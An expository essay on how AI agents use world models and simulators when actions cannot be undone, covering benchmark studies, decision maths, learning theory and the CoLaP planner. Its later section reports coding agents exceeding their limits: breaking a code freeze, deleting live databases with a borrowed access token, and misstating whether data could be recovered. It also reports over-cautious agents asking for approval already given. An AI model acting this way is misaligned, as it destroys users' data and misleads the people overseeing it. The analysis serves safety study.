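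Replanning is the most common remedy. The agent observes the world again and plans from the observed state instead of the predicted one, and error starts building up again from there. In the earlier example, a robot that observes the world every five steps never relies on a prediction that is off by more than 0.07 metres. Replanning helps only while the robot can still recover, so it can correct a small drift across a warehouse floor but not a fall off a loading dock.

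### Agents that had a simulator and did not use it well

In LeWorldModel and MuZero, fixed code runs the simulations. Agents built on language models often have to decide for themselves whether to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested how well nine language models made that decision. At each step, the agent could take an action or try it in a simulator, which returned the result without changing the real environment.

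The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating to a target, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions could not have caused any failure. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| | Cases with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator |
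|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they had access to a perfect simulator. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and the gains were small, although GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four tasks.

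The models simulated even less when they answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. The two Llama models used it in over a third of cases. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the nine models.

Qian and colleagues found that agents misused about 15% of the predicted results. Some got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. Others misread what the simulator returned, or sent it requests so vague that the resulting pictures confused them. Agents also tended to simulate only their first guess, so a plausible-looking result could make them more confident in a wrong answer. The researchers used GPT-4o to help sort the cases by cause, so the breakdown is less certain than the success rates. Agents that simulated more often succeeded less often, but that may be because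 hard cases prompt more simulation.

The newest of the nine models in the study was GPT-5, from 2025, and none had been specifically trained in when to simulate. Such training seems to help. *WM-R1* (2026) describes an agent for graphical interfaces whose simulations fell from about four per task early in training to 1.8 by the end, while its rewards rose. By then it simulated mainly when it was unsure what an action would do or when a mistake would spoil the rest of the task.

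An agent that rarely uses its simulator is not necessarily planning badly. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) reports that seeing a forecast led an agent to change its intended action on only 5.3% to 16.7% of steps. That rate may be appropriate if most of the agent's first choices were already good.

Some accounts hold that a system understands something only if it uses its model of that thing. Yildirim and Paul's definition suggests this view, because it requires the system's success to depend on the model. The simulator in the agent tasks could correctly answer any question about what an action would do. But for most of the nine models, adding the simulator did not improve the agent's performance, so by this standard it added no understanding. Researchers have similarly found structure inside language models that the models do not use.

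The study is much weaker evidence about what the agents understand without the simulator. GPT-5 had the highest success rate and rarely used the simulator. It may have relied on its own world model or on a policy that never looks ahead, and how often it called the simulator doesn't show which.

A strict version of the requirement, in which an agent must consult its predictions when it acts, would also separate LeWorldModel from Dreamer 4. LeWorldModel runs its world model every time it makes a plan. Dreamer 4's finished policy uses the world model's internal description of the scene but never simulates an action before taking it. Dreamer 4 did learn its best moves from the model's predictions, so it meets the requirement if practice inside the model counts as using it.

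## Why the value of simulation depends on whether mistakes can be undone

An agent that can easily undo an action often has little reason to simulate it, because it can try the action and see what happens. If a mistake would be permanent, the agent needs to know the result beforehand, and a prediction good enough for an action it could undo may be far too unreliable.

### Degrees of reversibility

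Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. A web agent that empties a shopping cart and refills it has still lost a few seconds. For planning, it is more useful to ask how much of the earlier situation the agent can restore, how reliably, and how much time, effort or money that would take.

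Canonaco and colleagues measure the cost of undoing an action with a budget k. A weak budget covers the lowest-cost way back that might work, while a strong budget covers the worst case of a plan that is sure to work. In their shopping example, every step costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart has a strong budget of 1. Once an order has shipped, getting the item back in the cart costs at least 12, because the agent has to return it, search again and add it again. The worst case has no upper limit, since the item may be unavailable each time the agent tries to add it. The average could still be modest, at 14 if adding the item worked half the time.

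Canonaco and colleagues tested whether 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks could be undone. They found plans that were sure to undo 383 of them within two steps. For another 506, they found plans that would eventually succeed, but with no limit on the number of steps. They proved that 158 were irreversible, and their tests could not classify 813.

Some actions can be undone only in part. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort the actions of language-model agents into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others can be undone exactly, as when an agent deletes a file it has created. A third class can only be compensated for, as when an agent sends a correction after a mistaken email. The fourth, which includes settled payments, can be neither undone nor compensated for. They conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility",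 since even a much better planner can't unsend an email.

Undoing an action can also do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes an agent that changes a file and later restores a saved copy. If a colleague has edited the file in the meantime, restoring the copy erases the colleague's work. In the paper's experiments, merging the versions solved this when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. Backups don't help if outsiders have already seen the change, because they may remember a public message after the agent deletes it.

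Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in the lowest of five classes, for tools that only read, and 115 in the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 were more severe. It is evidently hard to tell from a tool's description how far its effects can be undone.

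### What a simulation is worth

Suppose an action fails with probability p. Success brings a benefit B and failure costs C, which includes the cost of recovering. An agent that acts at once gets, on average,

(1 − p)B − pC.

An agent that simulates first pays c for the simulation. The simulation catches a share s of the failures, but also gives a false alarm for a share f of the actions that would have succeeded. If the agent acts only when there is no alarm, it gets

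(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)C − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from simulating:

p·s·C − (1 − p)·f·B − c.

The first term is the loss from the failures the agent avoids. The second is the benefit of the good actions it wrongly abandons, and the third is the resources the simulation uses.

Suppose that 10% of actions fail, and that the simulation catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms 5% of the time. A success is worth 10, and running a simulation subtracts 1. The table shows the average result for three sizes of loss from failure.

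| Cost of failure | Act at once | Simulate first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.45 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 6.55 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −91 | −12.45 | 0 |

When the penalty for failure is 5, simulating first leaves the agent 1.05 worse off than acting at once, so it should try the action without simulating. When the penalty is 1,000, simulating first leaves the agent 78.55 better off than acting at once. But it still loses 12.45 on average, so it would do better not to take the action.

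An action that the simulation doesn't flag still has a 2.3% chance of failing, but a benefit of 10 justifies only about a 1% risk of losing 1,000. Simulating first would beat doing nothing only if the simulation caught more than about 92% of failures, or more than 99.2% if the loss were 10,000. Irreversibility therefore tends to raise both the value of simulation and the accuracy it needs.

With these numbers, a simulator that catches 80% of failures is worth using only if the loss from a failure is between about 18 and 378. If the loss is smaller, the agent should act without simulating. If it is larger, the agent should not act unless it can get a better simulator.

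Engineers can also make the alarm more sensitive. If it caught 95% of failures with a 30% false alarm rate, the average result would rise from −12.45 to 0.3 when each failure loses 1,000. Making mistakes easier to undo may help more. If a cancellation period cut that loss to 50, the agent would gain 6.55 on average with the original simulator. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding ways to undo or compensate for actions, and leaving irreversible steps until late in a task.

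A simulator that catches 92% of failures among ordinary plans may catch a smaller share among the plans the agent chooses, because a search for the best plan tends to pick plans that the world model wrongly rates as good.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, use a similar formula to decide whether an agent should ask the user, search for information, act reversibly or commit to something irreversible. They score each option by its chance of success, minus weighted penalties for the burden of the interaction and the chance of an unauthorised irreversible action. To learn these values, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available kind of action. A controller trained on the results raised a small language model's overall score by up to 0.0575. The researchers had to choose the weights themselves, because trials cannot measure how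 bad an irreversible error is compared with a wasted question.

### A small risk taken many times

With the 2.3% risk of permanent failure per action from the earlier example, only about half of agents would survive 30 actions. If a much better simulator reduced that risk to 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 actions would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a risk of about one in 100,000 per action.

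This calculation assumes that each action carries a new risk. If 0.1% is instead the chance that a particular route across a frozen pond has a weak spot, and the ice never changes, a robot that crosses safely once can take the same route 1,000 times without further danger.

Failures do much less damage over many actions if the agent can recover from them. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time should expect one failure in 1,000 actions. If that failure does 5 units of harm and each success brings 10 units of benefit, the failure hardly matters. But if the failure permanently disables the agent, its average total benefit falls from 9,990 to about 6,300, because it also loses the benefit of all its later actions. The estimated harm of a permanent failure should include that loss, which makes the same accident worse for a new robot than for one about to be retired.

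*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds a theory of learning around this kind of multiplication. Its agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Standard theories of learning require only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose the risk is zero at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third, and so on. Over 1,000 steps, the average risk is only about 0.65%, but the chance of surviving them all is one in 1,000.

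### Traps

An agent can also learn from mistakes it recovers from. A robot that pushes a block too far finds out how easily the block slides and can correct its world model before the next push. Falling through the ice is equally informative, but the robot may never be able to use what it learned.

In learning theory, a trap is a state from which an agent can't get back to good results. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example with two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 each time, and the second leads to a state where the agent never earns anything again. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, so no learning method does well in both. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar pair of environments to show that an agent can be sure of learning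 to do well only if it can recover from its mistakes.

Many learning methods explore by sometimes choosing actions at random. Kosoy points out that such methods eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if one of two actions is fatal and an agent picks between them at random on 1% of steps, it has a 0.5% chance of choosing the fatal action at each step and less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

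Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent regularly starts over. The theorem about general agents rules out traps by requiring every state to be reachable from every other. Other theorists judge an agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent already in a trap would then count as successful, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

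A world model alone has no basis for predicting which of Kosoy's two actions is fatal if its training data contain neither. The information has to come from somewhere else, such as records of other agents' accidents, knowledge of physics that also applies to the new case, or a person who already knows the answer.

Whether mistakes can be undone also affects what success shows about understanding. An agent that can retry may succeed by trial and error, without predicting anything. Repeatedly avoiding permanent mistakes in unfamiliar situations is better evidence that an agent can answer what-if questions, unless it was lucky or someone told it what to do.

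### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, so it has to apply old advice to new situations. They assume that using one situation's advice in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two, where L is a constant. For example, advice to cross ice 30 centimetres thick should be nearly as safe to follow at 29 centimetres, but may be useless at 10.

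They first prove that this isn't enough in general. If there is no limit on how complex the mentor's policy can be, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the policy is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the agent can succeed. As the number of steps grows, both its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero. The agent mostly relies on what it has learned, and asks when a situation is too unlike those it has had advice about.

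The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with traps and no way to start over. But the guarantee can take an extremely long time to become useful. Halving the bound on the agent's average shortfall takes 16 times as much experience if one number describes each situation, and over four million times as much if ten numbers do. The result proves that safe learning of this kind is possible, but a robot with a camera would need a much faster method.

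Kosoy's agent comes closer to having a world model. It starts with a finite list of possible environments, each paired with a possible advisor, and drops any pair that comes to look too unlikely. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every pair still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap but needs only a small chance of choosing the best action, so the agent can eventually do better than the advisor. Plaut and colleagues' theory guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

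All these results depend on a mentor who knows where the traps are and can answer before the agent has to act. A doctor supervising a surgical robot might meet both conditions. But if nobody has been on the pond before, asking for help may not make a robot there any safer.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied a related problem in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) analysed decisions that destroy something irreplaceable. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Their central point was that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if the decision-maker will know more later.

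Suppose clearing a forest for farming brings 60 now and 60 later, for a total of 120. Keeping the forest brings 20 now. Its later value is equally likely to be 160 or nothing, depending on whether it turns out to contain a useful plant. Someone who has to choose once and for all should clear the forest, because keeping it is worth only 20 + 80 = 100 on average.

But someone who keeps the forest for now can find out about the plant before deciding again. If the plant is useful, they keep the forest and get 160. If not, they clear it and get 60. Waiting is therefore worth

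20 + 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 = 130,

which is better than clearing the forest at once.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the later benefit of keeping the forest and D is the later benefit of developing the land, the option value is

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]),

where E means the average over what the decision-maker might learn. Here it is 110 − 80 = 30. It can never be negative, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good on average as choosing before. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for government economists, instead compares waiting with the best immediate decision, which gives 130 − 120 = 10. On either definition, the value comes from learning. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing if no new information will arrive.

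Simulation can provide that information before the agent acts. If a simulation of the action in the earlier table were perfect and used no resources, the agent could take every good action and avoid every bad one, for an average benefit of 9. If a failure does 5 units of harm, acting without the simulation already gives an average of 8.5, so the simulation adds only 0.5. If a failure does 1,000 units of harm, an agent without the simulation should do nothing, so the simulation adds 9. An agent that can undo its actions can often learn the same thing by trying them.

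How much option value matters in practice is less clear. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a small survey about an Iowa lake, by contrast, giving up the chance to learn more accounted for over 75% of what people would otherwise have paid for cleaner water.

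### When caution costs too much

An agent that refuses to do anything it can't undo will never cause an irreversible disaster, but it also can't do ordinary tasks such as sending email. Reversibility is a poor guide to harm. Sending a thank-you note can't be undone, but it is almost always harmless. Booking the wrong hospital appointment may delay someone's treatment even if the appointment is easy to cancel.

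In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how blocking hard-to-undo actions affects an agent's task performance. Their program scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent could undo it, and blocks actions that score below 0.8. They tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but gpt-oss-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

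These scores measure completed tasks, not the harm that the program prevented, so they can't show whether the losses were worth it. They suggest that blocking hard-to-undo actions reduces task completion more when the agent was likely to get them right. The formula gives the same result, since a false alarm loses nothing if the action would have failed anyway.

Asking a person to approve risky actions avoids some of these losses but takes up the person's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless tasks and found that the rules would have made an agent ask for approval 1,904 times. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes, would have led to almost as many requests. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading them, and then the approvals provide little protection.

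Economists have also found limits to the argument for waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for avoiding irreversible commitments holds more widely than people had recognised but can fail, for instance when decision-makers are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that delay often reduces an action's benefits and can mean missing the chance to act.

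Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting late may allow irreversible warming, although acting early may waste money that can't be recovered. A robot at the edge of a frozen pond on a warm morning can have the same problem. If the ice is melting while the robot simulates its routes, the added risk of crossing later is a drawback of simulating.

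## How simulating agents fare when outcomes are irreversible

In November 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues published a planner for agents that may not get a second chance. They tested it on simulated tasks in which an agent can fall through ice, break its arm or drop a cube down a hole. The ice example, described at the beginning, shows why a planner has to predict more than whether something will go wrong.

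### A fall with a way out

In that example, half of all crossings end in a fall from which the agent can't get out, so crossing takes 30 chunks on average and the detour only 20. Now suppose the robot has a winch that can pull it out, so that a fall adds only 8 chunks to the 10 that a safe crossing takes. The average becomes

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14,

and the robot should go straight across. The ice is just as thin as before. Crossing is the better choice whenever a fall adds fewer than 20 chunks, so a planner that predicts the risk of falling perfectly still can't choose a route unless it also knows how long getting out would take.

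LeWorldModel's usual planner takes none of this into account. It makes one prediction for each plan, scores the plan by how close the predicted state is to the goal, and searches for a single fixed sequence of actions. Chowdhury and colleagues changed all three features in a planner they call CoLaP, but did not change the world model.

### One prediction for two outcomes

LeWorldModel's training penalises the square of each prediction error. When an action can have several results, the single prediction with the lowest expected penalty is their average. If 1 stands for a safe crossing and 0 for a fall, and both are equally likely, the model learns to predict 0.5, which matches neither outcome. Chowdhury and colleagues used a probe to classify predictions for moments just before real falls, and it typically labelled them "not fallen".

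They also prove that no planner can make up for this if its only information about the results of actions is the average. For example, two ponds might each have a detour of 20 chunks. On the safe pond, crossing always leads to an ordinary state that happens to have the description 0.5, and the agent arrives after 10 chunks. On the dangerous pond, crossing leads to a fall half the time. The model predicts 0.5 for both, so the planner has to treat them alike, however many plans it searches. Going round wastes 10 chunks on the safe pond, and crossing wastes 10 on average on the dangerous one. The ponds produce different records, unlike the two worlds that no data could distinguish, but the world model's training discards the difference.

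CoLaP therefore adds a small network that varies each prediction at random. For each plan, the planner makes eight rollouts, some of which may end in a fall, and averages their scores. The small network learns how much to vary the predictions by training on 5,000 recorded attempts that were not used to train LeWorldModel. A network's errors on its own training data are unusually small, so learning from those would have made the future look too certain. At one moment on the ice, two of the eight predictions showed a fall, close to the actual rate of 29%.

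### Close to the goal but unable to reach it

A robot stuck in the water near the far bank is closer to its goal than one that has just set off on the detour. A planner that scores states by their closeness to the goal therefore rates the stuck robot higher, even if it predicts the fall correctly. CoLaP instead estimates d(x, y), the smallest number of chunks needed to get from state x to state y.

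This estimate has to depend on direction. Falling in takes one chunk, so a measure that gives the same time both ways must treat climbing out as a one-chunk job too. The shortest way to the goal can't take longer than climbing out and carrying on from there, which means that

d(fallen, goal) ≤ d(fallen, ice) + d(ice, goal) ≤ 1 + d(ice, goal).

A fall would then seem to waste one chunk at most.

CoLaP learns a directional estimate of the time between states from recorded attempts, without anyone labelling the failures. Training pushes up the estimate between randomly chosen states, to a ceiling of roughly 50 chunks, but requires the estimate between consecutive recorded states to be no more than about one chunk. If the records contain a path of six steps from one state to another, the estimate for that path can't rise much above six. The records contain steps into the water but none out of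 it, so nothing limits the estimated time for getting out except the ceiling.

The measure shows only that nobody in the records came back, and coming back might still be possible. If engineers fitted the winch after collecting the data, CoLaP would still treat every fall as permanent until they retrained it.

### Checking which door is locked

A fixed sequence of actions can't depend on what the agent sees along the way. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of two doors, one of them locked at random, with a goal 10 chunks away through either. An agent that guesses wrong needs 8 more chunks to walk to the other door, so guessing takes 14 on average. A switch 2 chunks out of the way shows which door is locked, so checking first takes 12. A planner that considers only fixed sequences never visits the switch, because the visit adds 2 chunks to a fixed sequence and can't change which door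 the agent tries.

CoLaP gives each plan an alternative ending. It sorts the eight predicted futures into two groups by what the agent would observe after the first chunk or two, then picks the better ending for each group. This makes it valuable to look before committing, as it was for the landowner who waited to find out about the plant. The alternative ending helps only if the observation comes before the accident. A robot crossing ice, for example, needs some warning, such as a creak, in time to turn back.

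This branching raised success on the locked-door task from 59% to 87% when the true simulator replaced the learned model. CoLaP reached 71% with the learned model.

### What each change contributed

Chowdhury and colleagues tried the changes separately and together on four of the tasks, two in a pair of rooms and two with a robot arm. With the hazards switched off, a planner that used one predicted future and the directional measure succeeded in at least 99.5% of attempts on each task. The hazards therefore caused nearly all of its failures when they were switched on.

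| Predicted futures | Score | Branching | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Closeness to goal | No | 55.4% |
| One | Directional time | No | 67.9% |
| Eight | Closeness to goal | No | 61.9% |
| Eight | Time, same in both directions | No | 61.1% |
| Eight | Directional time | No | 88.9% |
| Eight | Directional time | Yes | 91.4% |

Using eight futures adds 6.5 points by itself and the directional measure adds 12.5, but together they add 33.5. Predicting a fall helps little if the planner scores a fallen robot as almost at its goal, and penalising falls helps little if the predictions never include one.

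More search did not make up for either. Chowdhury and colleagues gave the single-future planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans, so that it took as long as CoLaP to decide. Its success rate rose by 10 points on one ice task and changed by no more than 1.5 points on the other three tasks compared.

When the researchers raised the chance of falling on a typical crossing from 50% to 75% without retraining anything, CoLaP still succeeded on the same ice task 93.5% of the time, against 70.5% for the planner with one future. This is weaker evidence of good prediction than it looks, because a planner that already goes round the ice can succeed without predicting the increased risk.

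Over all nine tasks, CoLaP averaged 66.8% and LeWorldModel's published planner averaged 45.4%. The best alternative, which lacked only the branching, averaged 60.0%, but that comparison probably overstates CoLaP's advantage. On the four tasks in the table, the alternative's scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for 32 futures, and it did better with eight futures. Using the eight-future scores for those four tasks would reduce CoLaP's lead from nearly seven points to about three.

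### A cube that hardly shows

CoLaP did badly at handling objects. It succeeded in 13.5% of attempts to push a block past a pit, 50.5% when the pusher rather than the block could fall in, and 0.5% when a robot arm had to carry a cube over a table with a hole in it. Policies that learned from the same recordings without planning reached up to 42%, 65.5% and 32.5% on these tasks.

Even without the hazards, the planner with one future succeeded only 19.5%, 50.5% and 0% of the time on these tasks, so the hazards were not the main problem. In the cube task, the arm fills most of the image, and LeWorldModel's description of the scene barely changes when the cube moves. The planner drops the cube and copies the arm's pose from the goal image. However carefully a system weighs risks, it can't predict well what will happen to an object that its description almost leaves out.

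In the block-and-pit task, the safe route starts by moving the pusher away from its position in the goal picture, and the planner plans only five chunks ahead. LeWorldModel's own planner pushed the block straight across and did better, at 37.5%.

### Three thousand broken arms

CoLaP could learn which outcomes are permanent because its training data contained many of them. In the two robot-arm tasks, the arm broke in 15.5% and 21.6% of the 15,000 attempts recorded for each task, so the higher rate implies more than 3,000 broken arms. In a simulator, these accidents damage no real hardware. The researchers also used the simulator's record of positions to find moments near a hazard, and made those half of the training examples for the network that varies the predictions.

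CoLaP is therefore a good method for avoiding a known kind of accident when the world model captures the relevant features of the situation. It wouldn't help a robot discover that ice can break if no robot had ever been on a frozen pond. Nor would it help Kosoy's agent, which has two unknown actions, one of them fatal.

### Simulating a purchase before checkout

Software agents can sometimes get accident records more easily, since a failed attempt on a practice website breaks nothing. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such records to train language models as simulators of several text environments. One was WebShop, an imitation online shop where an agent has to buy a product that fits a description. Checking out ends the attempt, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. The trained simulators predicted WebShop's next state exactly right 77–79% of the time.

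Agents then had to simulate each purchase before making it. They checked out only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows success rates for different limits on the number of checks.

| | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
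| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Every agent did better with checks, but most gains were small. Even with 200 attempts per agent, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, and none of them was the best or worst shopper. Checks may have helped GPT-4o-mini so little because they can stop a bad purchase but can't find the right product. The strongest agents probably made fewer mistakes that the simulator could catch.

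Allowing more checks often made things worse. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the record the agent is working from, which changes how it behaves. Repetition alone might also contribute. If the simulator wrongly approves one bad purchase in ten, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved.

These agents benefited more from an imperfect simulator than most of the agents in Qian and colleagues' study did from a perfect one. GPT-4o, for example, did worse in that study when it could choose when to simulate, but simulation improved its results in WebShop. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but in WebShop the researchers decided in advance which action to simulate and how to use the result, and they chose the one action the agent couldn't undo.

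### Three deletions

Agents working on real systems have deleted data their users needed. An agent that does this may have made no prediction about the result, predicted it wrongly, or predicted it correctly and gone ahead anyway.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software platform Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent later said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had broken an explicit instruction. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that the rollback worked. The agent was thus wrong about whether its action could be undone. The reports don't establish what it expected the deletion to do.

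Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database with a single command. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked.

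By that account, the agent made a wrong prediction that it could have tested by looking up the volume and reading the documentation from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The documentation described the command as permanent, according to an employee's reply in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). The agent also admitted to breaking a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted was about Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, so its wording didn't strictly cover a storage volume, but asking before running the command would have followed the rule's spirit.

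A case from September 2026 looks like a plainer error about the state of the system. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing links to folders elsewhere on the computer. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files. A simulation based on the same mistake would have predicted a harmless clean-up.

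None of these reports shows an agent that correctly predicted the damage and caused it anyway. They can't rule that out either, because an agent's explanation after the event is poor evidence of what it predicted beforehand. A language model asked why it deleted a database can produce a plausible confession from the facts available to it, whether or not it predicted anything before acting. A prediction that the agent had to record before acting, as in WebShop, would be much better evidence.

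### Moving the point of no return

Railway has since changed the command that deleted the PocketOS database so that it waits 48 hours before erasing a volume. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, explains that deletions made from the company's dashboard already had this delay, while those sent by a program took effect at once. Like the robot's winch, the delay makes a wrong prediction much less serious. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, which is likely for a company's main database but not for an archive that nobody opens for months.

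The old arrangement would also have made a learned measure of reversibility unreliable. If an agent had learned from records of people deleting volumes on the dashboard and then restoring them, it would have concluded that deletions were recoverable, which was not true of the route the PocketOS agent took.

A backup is a weaker form of undo because it restores only what existed when someone made it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. But by then customers had arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent a day piecing reservations together from payments and emails.

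Backups can also disappear along with the original. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the agent that followed the links also damaged the project's Git history, which had no remote copy. Sometimes the backup simply fails. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish series whose makers had to edit a whole season again from the raw footage. (Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".)

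Another approach is to let the agent prepare changes without applying them. Railway's users can collect changes, review the differences and discard any they don't want before applying the rest. After Lemkin's case, Replit began separating test databases from live ones and started work on a planning-only mode. A test copy has an advantage over a learned world model because the agent sees what its action really does. Brooks's advice that the world is its own best model works well when there is a spare copy of the relevant part of the world. But the agent has to stay inside the copy. The PocketOS agent started in a test environment and left it using a token that gave access to everything.

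### Stopping when something is missing

An agent can also avoid a permanent mistake by not taking the next step until it has what it needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this informed abstention. The agent pauses, names what is missing, and then asks for it, checks it or hands over to a person. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- **Missing details:** a manager asks an agent to give Sarah a bonus, without specifying which Sarah or how much.
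- **Unconfirmed facts:** the agent can't tell whether its last change went through.
- **Missing approval:** the next step would commit the user to something that the user hasn't clearly agreed to.

Some researchers argue that agents tend to press on when details are missing because tests reward it. In many benchmarks, an agent that guesses correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may run out of turns and get none.

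Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven language models on 144 simulated office and computing tasks. In 120 hazardous tasks, something was missing and the agent should have stopped. The other 24 were safe because the agent had everything it needed, including permission. With no special instructions, GPT-4o stopped in 53% of the hazardous tasks and completed 19 of the safe ones. Given a written policy to pause before risky actions, it stopped in 83% of the hazardous tasks but completed only one safe task, and it kept asking for approval the user had already given.

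Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, completed only seven of the 24 safe tasks. It still failed to stop in 38% of the hazardous cases, so being cautious in general evidently doesn't ensure that an agent stops when it should.

The best results came from software placed between the agent and its tools. Before each call, it checks that every required detail is present and that the state of the system is known, and a separate language model judges whether the user has approved the action. With these checks, the seven agents stopped in 87.5–91% of hazardous cases and completed 75–92% of safe tasks. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to cases in which an agent declined without calling the tool, so it may be less alarming than it looks.

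These checks don't predict what an action will do. They would stop an agent whether or not it had a good world model, so behaving safely behind them doesn't show that an agent understands the danger. They also stop only the actions they cover. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway over the internet, so a check attached only to a list of approved tools would have missed it. For this reason, Crane argues that the systems that carry out the commands should enforce the limits and require a confirmation that an agent can't supply by itself.
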